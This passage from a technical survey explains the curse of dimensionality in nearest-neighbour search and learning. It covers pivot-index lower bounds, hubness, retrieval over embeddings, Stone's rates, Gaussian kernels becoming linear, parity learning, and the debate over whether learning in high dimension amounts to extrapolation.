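Suppose the query is 10 from the pivot, and the search has already found a candidate 2 from the query. A data point 15 from the pivot must be at least 5 from the query, so the search can discard it without computing its distance to the query. A data point 11 from the pivot might be only 1 from the query, so the search has to check it. The search only has to check points between 8 and 12 from the pivot.

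In two dimensions this works well. With 10,000 random points in a unit square and a query at the centre, the nearest neighbour is typically 0.0047 away. Once the search has found a candidate at that distance, a pivot in one corner rules out all but about 100 points, which lie in a thin ring. A second pivot in an adjacent corner narrows the ring to a tiny patch, which usually contains only the nearest neighbour.

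The same test fails for Pestov's 10,000 points in the 50-dimensional cube, where the nearest neighbour is typically 1.97 away. Distances from a typical pivot average 2.87, with a standard deviation of only 0.23. The search can discard a data point only if the point's distance from the pivot differs from the query's by more than 1.97, which is about six standard deviations of that difference. The pivot therefore rules out almost no points. A pivot in a corner of the cube is hardly better, because it raises the standard deviation only to 0.26.

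The decline starts at much lower dimensions. *Indexability, concentration, and VC theory* (Pestov, 2010) gives an example with 100,000 normally distributed points in 14 dimensions. For a query at the average distance from the pivot, the test rules out only about 3 per cent of the points.

Adding pivots has limited benefit. In *Curse of Dimensionality in Pivot-based Indexes*, Volnyansky and Pestov (2009) measure the work of a search by the number of distances it computes, which is the number of pivots $k$ plus the number of data points the pivots don't rule out. For any given pivot, all but a share $2\alpha(r/2)$ of points lie within $r/2$ of the median distance from it, where $\alpha$ is the concentration function defined earlier. If this holds for both the query and a data point, their distances to the pivot differ by at most $r$, so the pivot can't rule out that point in a search of radius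 $r$. So for all but a share $2k\,\alpha(r/2)$ of queries, $k$ pivots together rule out at most a share $2k\,\alpha(r/2)$ of the data points.

With a million random points on a unit sphere in 100 dimensions, the nearest neighbour is about 1.04 away and a typical point is about 1.41 away. A thousand pivots, wherever they are, can rule out at most 0.4 per cent of the points for nearly every query.

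### Indexes compared with a linear scan

Beyer and colleagues compared the published performance of several indexes with a linear scan, which most of the original studies had not done. Reading a disk from start to finish is much faster than fetching the same pages in scattered order. They conservatively assumed that a full scan takes 15 per cent as long as fetching every page separately, so an index had to avoid 85 per cent of the pages just to match the scan's speed.

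On that assumption, the scan beat both the SS-tree, which groups nearby points into nested spheres, and the R*-tree, which uses nested boxes, in every ten-dimensional test of finding the 20 nearest neighbours. It was far faster than a third index, the SR-tree, on artificial data in 16 dimensions, and usually faster on real data with 16 coordinates. Beyer and colleagues also tried to reproduce a result in which another index looked fast in high dimension, but the search radius was so small that few queries, if any, returned an answer.

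The 15 per cent figure reflects 1990s disks, and the break-even point differs on other hardware. The tests also used data with little contrast between near and far points. Beyer and colleagues expected some of these indexes to work well on clustered or low-dimensional data, which the original studies had not tried.

### Pestov's lower bounds

The pivot bound above concerns random points from a distribution, but whoever builds an index has seen the actual data and can exploit its accidental gaps and clusters. To cover this case, Pestov adds a result from statistical learning theory. If the regions an index can define are simple enough, the share of the data in each region is close to that region's probability under the distribution, even if the regions are chosen after seeing the data.

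His theorems assume that the number of points $n$ grows faster than any power of the dimension $d$ but more slowly than any exponential, as $2^{\sqrt d}$ does. An exact search with pivots must then compute at least on the order of

$$\frac{n}{d\log n}$$

distances on average. With fewer pivots than this, a fixed share of the data survives the test, and with more, the distances to the pivots alone cost that much. If the pivots are themselves data points, the search has to compute nearly all $n$ distances. *Curse of Dimensionality in the Application of Pivot-based Indexes* (2009) proves that, in the limit, at least half of all queries almost surely need a full scan, provided the index does not use too much storage. In its experiments on two kinds of data, no variety of pivot index did much better than the rest.

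Tree indexes split the data into two regions, then repeatedly split each region in two. At each split, a function whose value changes no faster than distance determines which side the query is on. The search can skip the other side if the query is farther from the boundary than from the nearest point found so far. In high dimension, such a function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so most queries lie close to the boundary and the search must explore both sides.

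For balanced trees, this reasoning suggests that search time is proportional to $n$. Pestov points out that this is not a proof, partly because unbalanced trees can be faster in practice. He proves a lower bound of order $n^{1/4}$, which for a million points is about 32 times an unknown constant. The bound grows faster than any power of the dimension, but it is far too small to explain why trees are slower than a linear scan at ten or sixteen dimensions.

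Each bound applies only to the type of index it was proved for. A more general conjecture is that any exact method with a search time polynomial in $d$ needs storage that grows faster than any power of $n$. It was still open when Pestov wrote, even for points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1.

### What approximate search gives up

An approximate search may return any point within $1+\epsilon$ times the distance to the nearest neighbour, and many methods are also allowed to fail occasionally. One approach projects the data onto a smaller number of randomly chosen directions. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss showed that a constant times $\ln n/\epsilon^2$ directions are enough to preserve all distances between $n$ points to within a factor of about $1\pm\epsilon$, whatever the original dimension. But for a million points and $\epsilon=0.1$, $\ln n/\epsilon^2$ is about 1,400 even before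 multiplying by the constant, so the guarantee helps only with very long vectors or a looser tolerance.

Another approach keeps an ordinary tree but skips regions that are unlikely to contain the answer, even when the triangle inequality cannot rule them out. Pestov cites experiments in which this made searches up to 300 times faster than exact search with the same index. His lower bounds do not apply here because they assume that the search opens every region that could contain the nearest neighbour. They also do not apply to random projections, which sometimes exaggerate distances and so need not concentrate as the functions in an exact index do. This exaggeration can also cause the search to miss the true nearest neighbour.

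The tolerance $\epsilon$ is only meaningful if the data have some contrast. Beyer and colleagues note that the points that make a query unstable are exactly the valid answers to an approximate search. With $\epsilon=0.1$, about half of the million normal points in the earlier thousand-dimensional example would be acceptable answers. The same tolerance admits far fewer of the SIFT image descriptions, whose average distance is more than four times the nearest. Structure in the data also makes it safer for a search to skip regions, because a query's close neighbours tend to lie together in a few of them.

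### Hubs

Even an exact search can return some points far more often than others. For a data set of $n$ points, let $N_k(x)$ be the number of other points that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. Each of the $n$ points has a list of $k$ neighbours, so the average of $N_k$ is exactly $k$. A hub is a point with a count much higher than $k$. Since the average is fixed, other points must have counts below $k$, and those that appear in few lists or none are called antihubs.

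Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, measured hubs by the skewness of $N_k$, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and large when a few points have very high counts. They drew 10,000 random points with independent coordinates, used $k=5$, and computed the rank correlation between a point's count and its distance from the centre of the data.

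| Dimension | Skewness, uniform | Skewness, normal | Correlation with distance from centre, uniform | Correlation, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 | −0.80 | −0.88 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

In three dimensions, a point's position has almost no effect on how many nearest-neighbour lists it appears in, but in a hundred dimensions the points nearest the centre are the hubs. For normally distributed data, the biggest hubs appear in hundreds of lists, while the average point appears in five.

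This happens because the average squared distance from a point $x$ to normally distributed data, $d+\|x\|^2$, is smaller when $x$ is closer to the centre. Between a point at the typical distance from the centre and one that is two standard deviations closer, the difference in average distance to the data is 0.59 in three dimensions and 0.96 in a hundred, and it approaches 1 as the dimension grows. Radovanović and colleagues prove that, beyond some dimension, the difference keeps increasing.

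In three dimensions, an advantage of one unit hardly matters, because a query's nearest neighbour comes from its immediate surroundings, whatever the average distance to the other points. In a thousand dimensions, one unit is a large advantage, because the nearest of a million points is only about four units closer than a typical one. The central point is roughly 600 times as likely as the typical one to come within the distance at which a typical query finds its nearest neighbour. In a hundred dimensions, it is about 70 times as likely.

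Hubs therefore form only if the data have a centre under the distance measure used. Radovanović and colleagues found no hubs when they compared normally distributed points by cosine, which ignores how far each point is from the origin. Hubs also disappear when the number of points is large enough relative to the dimension.

They then examined 50 real data sets with $k=10$ and found a rank correlation of 0.62 between dimension and skewness. Skewness was 0.09 for a medical data set with three coordinates and 8.8 for 2,000 film reviews described by 11,885 word counts. Real data usually had milder hubs than independent coordinates would produce. Shuffling the values within each coordinate of a handwriting data set, which destroys the dependence between coordinates, raised its skewness from 0.8 to 5.5. Hubs in real data also tended to lie near the centres of clusters rather than the centre of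 the whole data set. Reducing the number of coordinates by principal component analysis barely changed the skewness until only a small percentage of the coordinates remained.

### How hubs affect classification

A hub with the wrong label can lead to errors on every query that has it as a neighbour. Radovanović and colleagues call a point's appearance in another point's neighbour list "bad" if the two have different labels. The share of bad appearances ranged from 1 per cent for digits written with a pen to 80 per cent for an abalone data set with 29 classes.

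The share of wrong neighbours was almost unrelated to skewness, with a rank correlation of −0.08. It was much more closely related to how often different classes fell into the same cluster, with a correlation of 0.85. So data sets with strong hubs do not have more wrong neighbours overall, but the wrong neighbours are more often the same few points.

To test whether hubs do harm, the researchers reduced the votes of points with many bad appearances. A point two standard deviations above the average number of bad appearances got 14 per cent of a normal vote. This weighting made $k$-nearest-neighbour classification more accurate on six data sets. The comparison does not isolate the effect of hubs, because the weighting uses the labels and would also reduce errors from a point that appears only moderately often but is usually wrong.

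Other methods can benefit from the same points. Many of the points with the most bad appearances lie near the border between classes, which support vector machines model, so removing them lowered the machines' accuracy more than removing random points did. When only a few points had labels, a method that spreads labels through a network of neighbours generally did better if those points were hubs, and did much worse if they were antihubs.

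### Searches over learned embeddings

Many search systems find texts or images by comparing their embeddings. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers a question using passages found by such a search, so a poor search can miss the evidence needed to answer it.

In June 2026, *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* reported that nearest-neighbour search becomes less reliable as dimension grows. Small disturbances changed the top result more often, hubs became stronger, and a simulated retrieval system found the relevant item less often. These results come from sets of 500 random vectors with 2 to 10,000 coordinates. The study tested no real embeddings, and it acknowledges that their structure could strengthen or weaken the effects.

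Its results on instability are also hard to attribute to lost contrast alone. In the earlier calculation for a million normal points, an equal error in every coordinate was no more disruptive in 100,000 dimensions than in 1,000.

Hubs can dominate searches of real text. *HypRAG* (2026) used 100,000 passages and 6,980 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of web-search questions, and retrieved ten passages for each query. The search could retrieve at most 69,800 different passages, so it had to miss at least 30 per cent, and random lists would have missed about 50 per cent. With one way of condensing a passage into a vector, it missed 97.45 per cent. The remaining 2,550 or so passages each appeared in 27 lists on average.

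This is an extreme case, which *HypRAG* attributes to a condensing method that pulls the vectors towards the centre of the space. A method designed to avoid this produced a quarter of the skewness of ordinary averaging, so how severe hubs are depends heavily on how the model builds its vectors.

A retrieval system can also correct for hubs after the model has computed its similarity scores. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) rescales the scores so that an item close to nearly every query loses its advantage. In searches that match text with images or videos, the rescaled scores produced less skewness than either the original scores or an earlier correction.

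A relevant document can also go missing without any hubs. Ashrafi and Roth (2026), in *The Crowded Embedding Space*, give the example of a film noir among a great many ordinary crime films. If other documents are scattered at random with density $\lambda$, and the right one is at distance $r$ from the query, the chance that no other document is closer is about

$$e^{-\lambda V_d r^d}.$$

Suppose a random crime film has a 0.1 per cent chance of being closer to the query than the right film, and the search returns ten results. With 5,000 crime films, the right film has a 97 per cent chance of being among them. With 10,000 the chance is 46 per cent, and with 20,000 it is 0.5 per cent. Ashrafi and Roth present this as a theoretical model, not a measurement of a working system. The same crowding would occur in two dimensions, so the effect does not require high dimension.

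Some hubs are harmless. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) by comparing a vector for the preceding text with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) finds that the hubs in this comparison are common tokens that suit the context. A word such as "the" is often the right next word, so its vector should be close to the vectors of many texts, and correcting for this would make the predictions worse.

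Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, ask why searches over embeddings work as well as they do. They look for conditions under which distances keep their contrast as dimension grows. One case is a system that represents each text by several vectors. For a query with vectors $A$ and a document with vectors $B$, the Chamfer distance finds the closest match for each query vector and adds up the results:

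$$\sum_{a\in A}\,\min_{b\in B}\|a-b\|.$$

Lakshman and colleagues prove that the Chamfer distance keeps its contrast if the distances between individual vectors have enough contrast, under some further conditions that they report hold comfortably in practice. Averaging over all pairs of vectors can destroy the contrast. Suppose one of a document's 100 vectors is at distance 0.5 from a single query vector and the other 99 are at 1.4. The Chamfer distance is 0.5, compared with 1.4 for a document whose vectors are all at 1.4, but the average distance is 1.391, less than 1 per cent below 1.4.

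Another case is a search with a filter, such as a shop's search for products with free delivery. If the system adds a large enough penalty to the distance of every product that fails the filter, the distances keep their contrast even where they would lose it without the penalty. But this contrast is only between products that pass the filter and products that fail it, and the distances among those that pass are as nearly equal as before.

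## How much data do local methods need, and which methods need less?

However quickly a search finds the nearest neighbour, that neighbour's answer may be wrong for the query. How wrong it can be depends on the target function $f$, which gives the correct answer at each point. Suppose that $f$ never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance:

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le L\,\|x-y\|.$$

Using a neighbour at distance $r$ can then add at most $Lr$ to a prediction's error. For the houses in the opening example, $L$ was 40,000 euros. Known answers usually contain noise, since two identical houses rarely sell for the same price. Let the noise be independent between examples, with mean zero and variance $\eta^2$.

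### Balancing distance against noise

Koski's lecture notes split the expected squared error of a $k$-nearest-neighbour average into a part due to distance and a part due to noise. Averaging $k$ answers reduces the noise to $\eta^2/k$, as Koski shows, but a larger $k$ brings in neighbours from farther away. In a fixed dimension with many examples, the $k$-th neighbour is at a distance of about $c\,(k/n)^{1/d}$, where $c$ depends on the density and the dimension. The squared error is therefore at most about

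$$L^2c^2\left(\frac kn\right)^{2/d} + \frac{\eta^2}{k}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives a best $k$ proportional to $n^{2/(2+d)}$. Both terms then shrink at the same rate, and the squared error falls as

$$n^{-2/(2+d)}.$$

To halve it, someone has to multiply the number of examples by $2^{1+d/2}$.

| Dimension | Squared error falls as | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
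|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^{-2/3}$ | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 2 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times | 100 times |
| 10 | $n^{-1/6}$ | 64 times | a million times |
| 20 | $n^{-1/11}$ | 2,048 times | $10^{11}$ times |
| 100 | $n^{-1/51}$ | $2\times10^{15}$ times | $10^{51}$ times |

Noise is only a small part of the difficulty in high dimension. Without noise, the best choice is $k=1$ and the squared error falls as $n^{-2/d}$, so halving it in 20 dimensions still takes 1,024 times as much data.

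The guarantee can be nearly useless at realistic sample sizes. In the earlier example of a million normal points in a thousand dimensions, predicting with the nearest neighbour's value limits the error to about $40.6L$, and using a typical point's value limits it to about $44.7L$. By the concentration of measure, $f$ is within $1.96L$ of its median at 95 per cent or more of all query points. If the median were known, predicting it everywhere would give a guarantee about twenty times as tight for those queries.

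### Stone's lower bound

Charles Stone proved in 1982 that if the limit $L$ is all we know about the target, no method has a better worst-case rate than $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, so the slow rate is not a result of averaging neighbours. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, count this bound among the formal barriers that made early AI research fragile, though they do not claim that it caused the field's slumps.

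A rough argument shows where the rate comes from. Divide the unit cube into cells of width $h$, and let the target have one bump in each cell, pointing up or down at random. A bump can be about $Lh/2$ high without breaking the limit on the slope. Only the examples inside a cell carry information about its bump, and there are about $nh^d$ of them. Their average has a noise variance of $\eta^2/(nh^d)$, so no method can reliably tell up from down if

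$$L^2h^2 \approx \frac{\eta^2}{n h^d}.$$

Solving for $h$ gives $h \propto n^{-1/(2+d)}$. A method that has to guess the direction of most bumps has a squared error of order $L^2h^2$, which is proportional to $n^{-2/(2+d)}$.

This applies to neural networks as much as to nearest neighbours. But it concerns the worst target that the limit $L$ allows, and a method can do much better if it exploits further structure in the target.

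This lower bound is consistent with Cover and Hart's guarantee for the one-neighbour rule and with an earlier theorem of Stone's. In 1977 he proved that the error of the $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier approaches the lowest possible error for every data distribution in a fixed dimension, provided that $k$ goes to infinity and $k/n$ to zero. Both guarantees apply to a fixed target as $n$ grows without limit, whereas the lower bound uses a different target for each $n$, with narrower bumps as $n$ increases. The guarantees imply only that each of these targets becomes easy to learn once $n$ is large enough.

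### When the dimension grows with the data

Pestov (2011), in *Is the k-NN classifier in high dimensions affected by the curse of dimensionality?*, points out that Stone's 1977 theorem fails in infinite dimension, where k-NN never learns a certain classification problem with normally distributed data. He then examines what happens when the dimension grows with the number of examples.

His analysis concerns a classifier that takes a vote among $k$ approximate neighbours, which can be any points within $1+c$ times the distance to the true $k$-th neighbour. If the dimension is fixed, the data have a density, and $k$ grows faster than $\ln n$ but more slowly than $n$, this classifier also reaches the lowest possible error, even if an adversary picks the $k$ points. The enlarged ball holds about $(1+c)^d$ times as many points as the exact one, but this factor is constant when $d$ is fixed, so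 the ball still shrinks onto the query.

The factor matters a great deal in high dimension. With $k=20$ and $c=0.5$, Pestov found that the enlarged ball held an average of 60 points for a real data set of low intrinsic dimension and 1,742 for normally distributed data in 14 dimensions. If $d$ grows faster than $\ln n$ and the data are high-dimensional in the sense of concentration of measure, the ball around almost every query eventually holds at least half of the data. Picking $k$ points at random is then a valid approximate search, and the vote is meaningless. Preventing this would require the number of examples to grow exponentially with the dimension.

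Exact neighbours can still be informative under these conditions, as in the earlier example of two overlapping classes, but they can also fail systematically. In *On high-dimensional modifications of the nearest neighbor classifier* (2024), the one-neighbour rule had an error rate close to one half in high dimension in two of three examples. In the third, the classes differed only in location. A difference in spread is enough to cause such a failure. Suppose class A has variance 1 in every coordinate, class B has variance 2, and both have the same mean. The squared distance between two points of class B is then about $4d$, but between a point of class B and one of class A it is only about $3d$. In high dimension, nearly every query from class B therefore has a nearest neighbour from class A, while queries from class A are classified correctly, so about half of all predictions are wrong. A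 rule that uses only a point's distance from the mean would separate the classes almost perfectly, because that squared distance is close to $d$ in class A and $2d$ in class B.

### Why a Gaussian kernel becomes linear

Kernel machines, such as support vector machines and kernel ridge regression, predict with a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training points:

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\, e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}.$$

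Unlike kernel averaging, these methods choose the coefficients $\alpha_i$ to fit the known answers. When all squared distances are close to one value, the Gaussian kernel is nearly linear in squared distance, because a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. This is true even though the kernel fades with distance and so looks local.

For standard normal data, the squared distance between two points is $2d+\delta$, with

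$$\delta = (\|x\|^2-d)+(\|x_i\|^2-d)-2\langle x,x_i\rangle.$$

Choose the bandwidth $h=\sqrt d$, so that it keeps pace with the typical distance. The exponent is then $-1-\delta/2d$. Since $\delta/2d$ has a standard deviation of only $1.4/\sqrt d$, the exponential is close to the first terms of its expansion:

$$e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2d} \approx e^{-1}\left[1-\frac{\|x\|^2-d}{2d}-\frac{\|x_i\|^2-d}{2d}+\frac{\langle x,x_i\rangle}{d}\right].$$

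Only the inner product depends on the positions of $x$ and $x_i$ relative to each other, and it is linear in $x$. Summing the kernels, weighted by their coefficients, gives a constant, a small correction for the length of $x$, and the linear function $\langle x,\sum_i\alpha_ix_i\rangle/(e\,d)$. In the example with a million points in a thousand dimensions, the nearest neighbour's kernel value is 0.44 and a typical point's is 0.37, so the prediction depends on the whole data set and hardly at all on the neighbourhood.

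That each kernel value is nearly linear does not prove that a method using all $n^2$ of them is, because small errors could add up. El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, proved that they do not when $n$ and $d$ are of similar size. He considered data made by a linear transformation of independent coordinates, and the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training points. For the kernel above and standard normal data, this matrix is close to

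$$0.37\,\frac{XX^{\top}}{d}+0.26\,I+\text{terms for the constant and the lengths},$$

where $XX^\top$ contains the inner products between training points and $I$ is the identity matrix. The approximation error goes to zero in operator norm, which measures the most that a matrix can stretch any vector. The two matrices therefore have nearly the same eigenvalues, and kernel principal component analysis, a popular way to look for curved structure in data, finds little that the ordinary linear version would miss. *The spectrum of random kernel matrices* (2012) extends such results to kernels that are less smooth.

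A much narrower bandwidth avoids the linear approximation but makes the kernel value between different points almost zero. With $h=1$ in the same example, the value between a query and the nearest of the million points is about $10^{-357}$. El Karoui shows that if the distances are not rescaled as the dimension grows, the kernel matrix rapidly approaches the identity. A kernel machine can then fit every training answer exactly and still predict almost zero everywhere else.

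El Karoui also warns that real data may not have the geometry of these models. The arguments for linearity and for nearly equal distances may not apply to clustered data.

### Polynomials of higher degree

The expansion leaves out small but nonzero quadratic and higher terms, which a method can magnify if it has enough examples. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, worked out how many examples that takes. They drew points uniformly from a sphere in $d$ dimensions and considered kernels whose value stays the same when both points rotate together, such as the Gaussian kernel.

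**Theorem.** If the number of examples $n$ is below $d^{\,\ell+1-\delta}$ for a whole number $\ell$ and a fixed $\delta>0$, then no such kernel method has a smaller error than the best polynomial of degree $\ell$, except by an amount that vanishes as the dimension $d$ grows.

Under some conditions on the kernel, kernel ridge regression achieves this error once $n$ exceeds $d^{\,\ell+\delta}$. In 100 dimensions, this means roughly that a kernel method learns only the linear part of the target from a hundred to ten thousand examples. It also learns the quadratic part by about a million examples and the cubic part by about a hundred million.

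These thresholds reflect the number of coefficients to estimate. A polynomial of degree $\ell$ in $d$ variables has about $d^\ell/\ell!$ coefficients. A kernel that treats all directions alike favours none of these coefficients, so it needs nearly $d^3$ examples to learn $x_1^3-3x_1$, even though this target depends on a single coordinate.

For some targets, the kernel needs fewer examples than Stone's rate implies. Learning a quadratic function in 100 dimensions takes somewhat more than ten thousand examples, rather than a number exponential in the dimension. This is because the kernel is no longer a local method but a form of polynomial regression.

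### Parity and functions with many variations

Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005), in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, argue that the dimension matters less than how often the target varies. A method that relies only on smoothness needs nearby examples to predict well, so a target with many ups and downs requires examples for all of them. This applies even if the ups and downs follow a simple rule.

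Parity is the standard example. Take strings of $d$ bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and let the answer be the product of the bits, so that changing any one bit reverses the answer. Suppose a nearest-neighbour method is given the answers for all $2^d$ strings except the query. The $d$ nearest strings each differ from the query in one bit, so they all have the wrong answer, and the method is wrong every time. Yet the rule can be stated in one sentence. Bengio and colleagues point out that such a function can have low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program computes it, and suggest that non-local methods could therefore learn some functions of this kind without much specific knowledge of the subject.

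A short proof in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025) shows how badly kernel methods do if any subset of the bits might determine the answer. There are $2^d$ such parity functions, one for each subset. The average product of two different ones over all strings is zero, so they behave like $2^d$ perpendicular vectors of length 1. With $n$ examples, a kernel method can only produce combinations of the $n$ functions $K(x,x_i)$, which span a space of at most $n$ dimensions. The squared lengths of the $2^d$ vectors' projections onto such a space add up to at most $n$. On average over the parities, the squared error is therefore at least $1-n/2^d$, and a method that guarantees an error of at most $\epsilon$ for every parity needs

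$$n \ge (1-\epsilon)\,2^d.$$

This bound also applies to kernels that are not local, so locality does not fully explain it. The obstacle is that the method's $n$ building blocks are fixed before any answers are used. Someone who knew the relevant bits for one particular parity could design a kernel that learns it easily. Rotation-invariant kernels, which treat all directions alike, also cannot efficiently learn the parity of all the bits. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) proves this, extending a result for Gaussian kernels that it credits to Bengio and colleagues.

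An algorithm designed for parity needs very few examples. Write the bits as 0 and 1 and let $s_j$ be 1 if bit $j$ matters and 0 if not. The answer is then $s_1x_1+\dots+s_dx_d$, counted as 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Each example is a linear equation in the unknowns $s_j$. With three bits, suppose the examples are 110 with answer 1, 011 with answer 0, and 111 with answer 0:

$$s_1+s_2=1,\qquad s_2+s_3=0,\qquad s_1+s_2+s_3=0.$$

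Subtracting the first equation from the third gives $s_3=1$ (in this arithmetic $-1$ and $1$ are the same), so $s_2=1$ and $s_1=0$. These three examples determine the answer for all eight strings. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* calls this the standard method, which needs a number of examples proportional to the number of bits. With 20 bits, 30 random examples determine the rule with 99.9 per cent probability. A kernel method that guarantees a squared error of one half for every parity needs at least 524,288 examples.

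### Can neural networks learn parity?

Learning by solving equations is fragile, because one wrong label can spoil the solution. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) considers parities that depend on only $k$ of the bits. If three bits out of 100 matter, there are 161,700 possible rules, and a few dozen examples contain enough information to identify the right one. But researchers believe that any algorithm that tolerates a constant share of wrong labels must do about as much work as trying every subset of $k$ bits, up to a constant factor in the exponent, so a learner may have enough examples but too little computing time to find the rule.

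Neural networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, also have trouble learning long parities. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which, on 30-bit parities, a standard network did no better than guessing. The direction of the adjustment is almost the same whichever parity is the target, and the differences shrink exponentially with the number of bits, so the adjustments carry almost no information about which parity is correct.

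Other ways of training avoid this difficulty. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that the difficulty exists and that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn parity efficiently when it works through intermediate steps. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) tested TabPFN-v2, a transformer already trained on many other data tables. Given 127 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, it predicted the parity of the rest with over 99 per cent accuracy. By the bound above, a kernel method with 127 examples has an average squared error of at least 0.88 over all ten-bit parities, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

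### Methods that use other kinds of structure

Few practical targets resemble parity, and many have some structure that a method can use instead of closeness. The simplest such structure is linearity. A linear function of $d$ coordinates has $d$ coefficients, and the error of a least-squares fit is about $\eta^2d/n$. If only $s$ coefficients are non-zero, sparse regression methods can reduce the error to order $\eta^2s\ln d/n$ under suitable conditions.

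An additive target is a sum of separate functions, one for each coordinate. Stone showed in 1985 that it can be learned at the one-dimensional rate, however many coordinates there are. A compositional target combines its inputs in stages, and each step within a stage uses only a few numbers. The first stage might combine 64 inputs in 32 pairs, and the second might combine the 32 results in 16 pairs. Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved in 2020 that suitable deep neural networks learn compositional targets at a rate that, up to logarithmic factors, depends on the number of inputs to each step rather than the total number of inputs.

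| What is known about the target | Squared error falls as | Data needed to halve it in 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Limited slope only | $n^{-2/(2+d)}$ | 2,048 times |
| Also built from steps with two inputs | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| Also additive | $n^{-2/3}$ | 2.8 times |
| Linear, sparse or not | $n^{-1}$ | 2 times |

None of these rates contradicts Stone's lower bound, because each assumption excludes most of the targets with a random bump in every cell.

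An example shows how much this can matter. The points are standard normal in a thousand dimensions, and the target is the first coordinate, $f(x)=x_1$. The known answers contain noise with variance 1, the same as the variance of the target. The table gives the average squared difference between the prediction and the true target.

| Method | Examples | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the mean | none | 1.00 |
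| Copy the nearest neighbour | 1,000,000 | 2.65 |
| Average the 200 nearest neighbours | 1,000,000 | 0.82 |
| Linear regression on all coordinates | 10,000 | 0.11 |
| Linear regression on the most correlated coordinate | 100 | 0.01 |

Copying the value of the nearest of a million examples is much less accurate than ignoring the data. Averaging 200 neighbours, which is close to the best number here, gives a prediction in the right direction but only about a tenth of the right size, because the neighbours' coordinates hardly resemble the query's. Fitting the coefficients of a kernel machine can correct the size, and the machine then behaves much like linear regression. The last method needs only a hundred examples because it assumes that a single coordinate matters, although it still has to identify which one.

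These methods need less data only if their assumptions about the target are right. If the target were $x_1^2$, both linear methods would do no better than predicting the mean, however much data they had, while an additive model could still learn it. Nearest neighbours would need more data to learn either target than any possible data set could contain.

Neural networks can learn some of this structure from the data. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a target that is the output of a single neuron, a fixed curved function of one weighted sum of the inputs. A rotation-invariant kernel method can fit only a polynomial part of this target, with a degree limited by the number of examples, so some error remains when the sample size is any fixed power of $d$. Gradient descent on a single neuron learns the same target efficiently because it can turn the neuron's weights towards the one direction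 the target depends on. Very wide networks whose weights barely change during training lack this advantage because they behave like kernel methods.

Schmidt-Hieber's theorem shows that a network from a suitable class will predict well if it fits the data well enough. It does not show that training will find such a network. Ordinary gradient descent fails on parity, for example, even though parity is a compositional target in which each step multiplies two numbers.

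### Is learning in high dimension always extrapolation?

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) claim that above about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training points. In two dimensions the convex hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. They call a prediction interpolation if the new point lies in the hull, and extrapolation otherwise. They therefore dispute the common explanation that learning methods work by interpolating between training examples and fail when they have to extrapolate.

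This is easy to check for points spread evenly over a ball. In 100 dimensions, half of all query points lie more than 0.993 of the way from the centre to the surface. A plane through such a query, at right angles to the line from the centre, cuts off a small cap of the ball. If no training point lies in the cap, the query is outside the convex hull of the training points. The cap holds less than about $10^{-95}$ of the ball's volume, so even $10^{90}$ training points would almost always leave the query outside.

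The theorem that Balestriero and colleagues print gives a much smaller number because it misapplies a result by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi. It implies that a new point almost surely falls inside the convex hull of the training points once there are more than $2^{d/2}/d$ of them, or about $10^{13}$ in 100 dimensions. Bárány and Füredi studied when all the points of a random sample are corners of their own hull. That stops being true as soon as a single unusually central point falls inside, which takes far less data than enclosing a typical new point. By understating the data needed, the error makes the paper's case look weaker than it is.

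Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, using small sets of the 512 coordinates that a trained neural network computes for each image. They measured the share of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images. Across three image collections, this share was 90 to 95 per cent with 10 coordinates, 21 to 52 per cent with 20, and 0 to 14 per cent with 30. Adding the remaining coordinates cannot raise this share.

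An earlier paper, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), used the same definition and argued that data of high intrinsic dimension require extrapolation. Balestriero and colleagues found that data of low intrinsic dimension can require it too. In one of their experiments, the data lay on a one-dimensional curve that bent through many dimensions, and new points on the curve still fell outside the hull. Whether new points fall outside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data.

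That experiment also shows the main problem with the definition, which is that it ignores distance. If 1,000 training points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, any other point on the circle is outside their hull, so predicting there counts as extrapolation. Yet that point is within 0.0032 of a training point and no more than 0.000005 outside the hull. Conversely, the midpoint between two distant clusters is inside the hull, although there may be no example near it.

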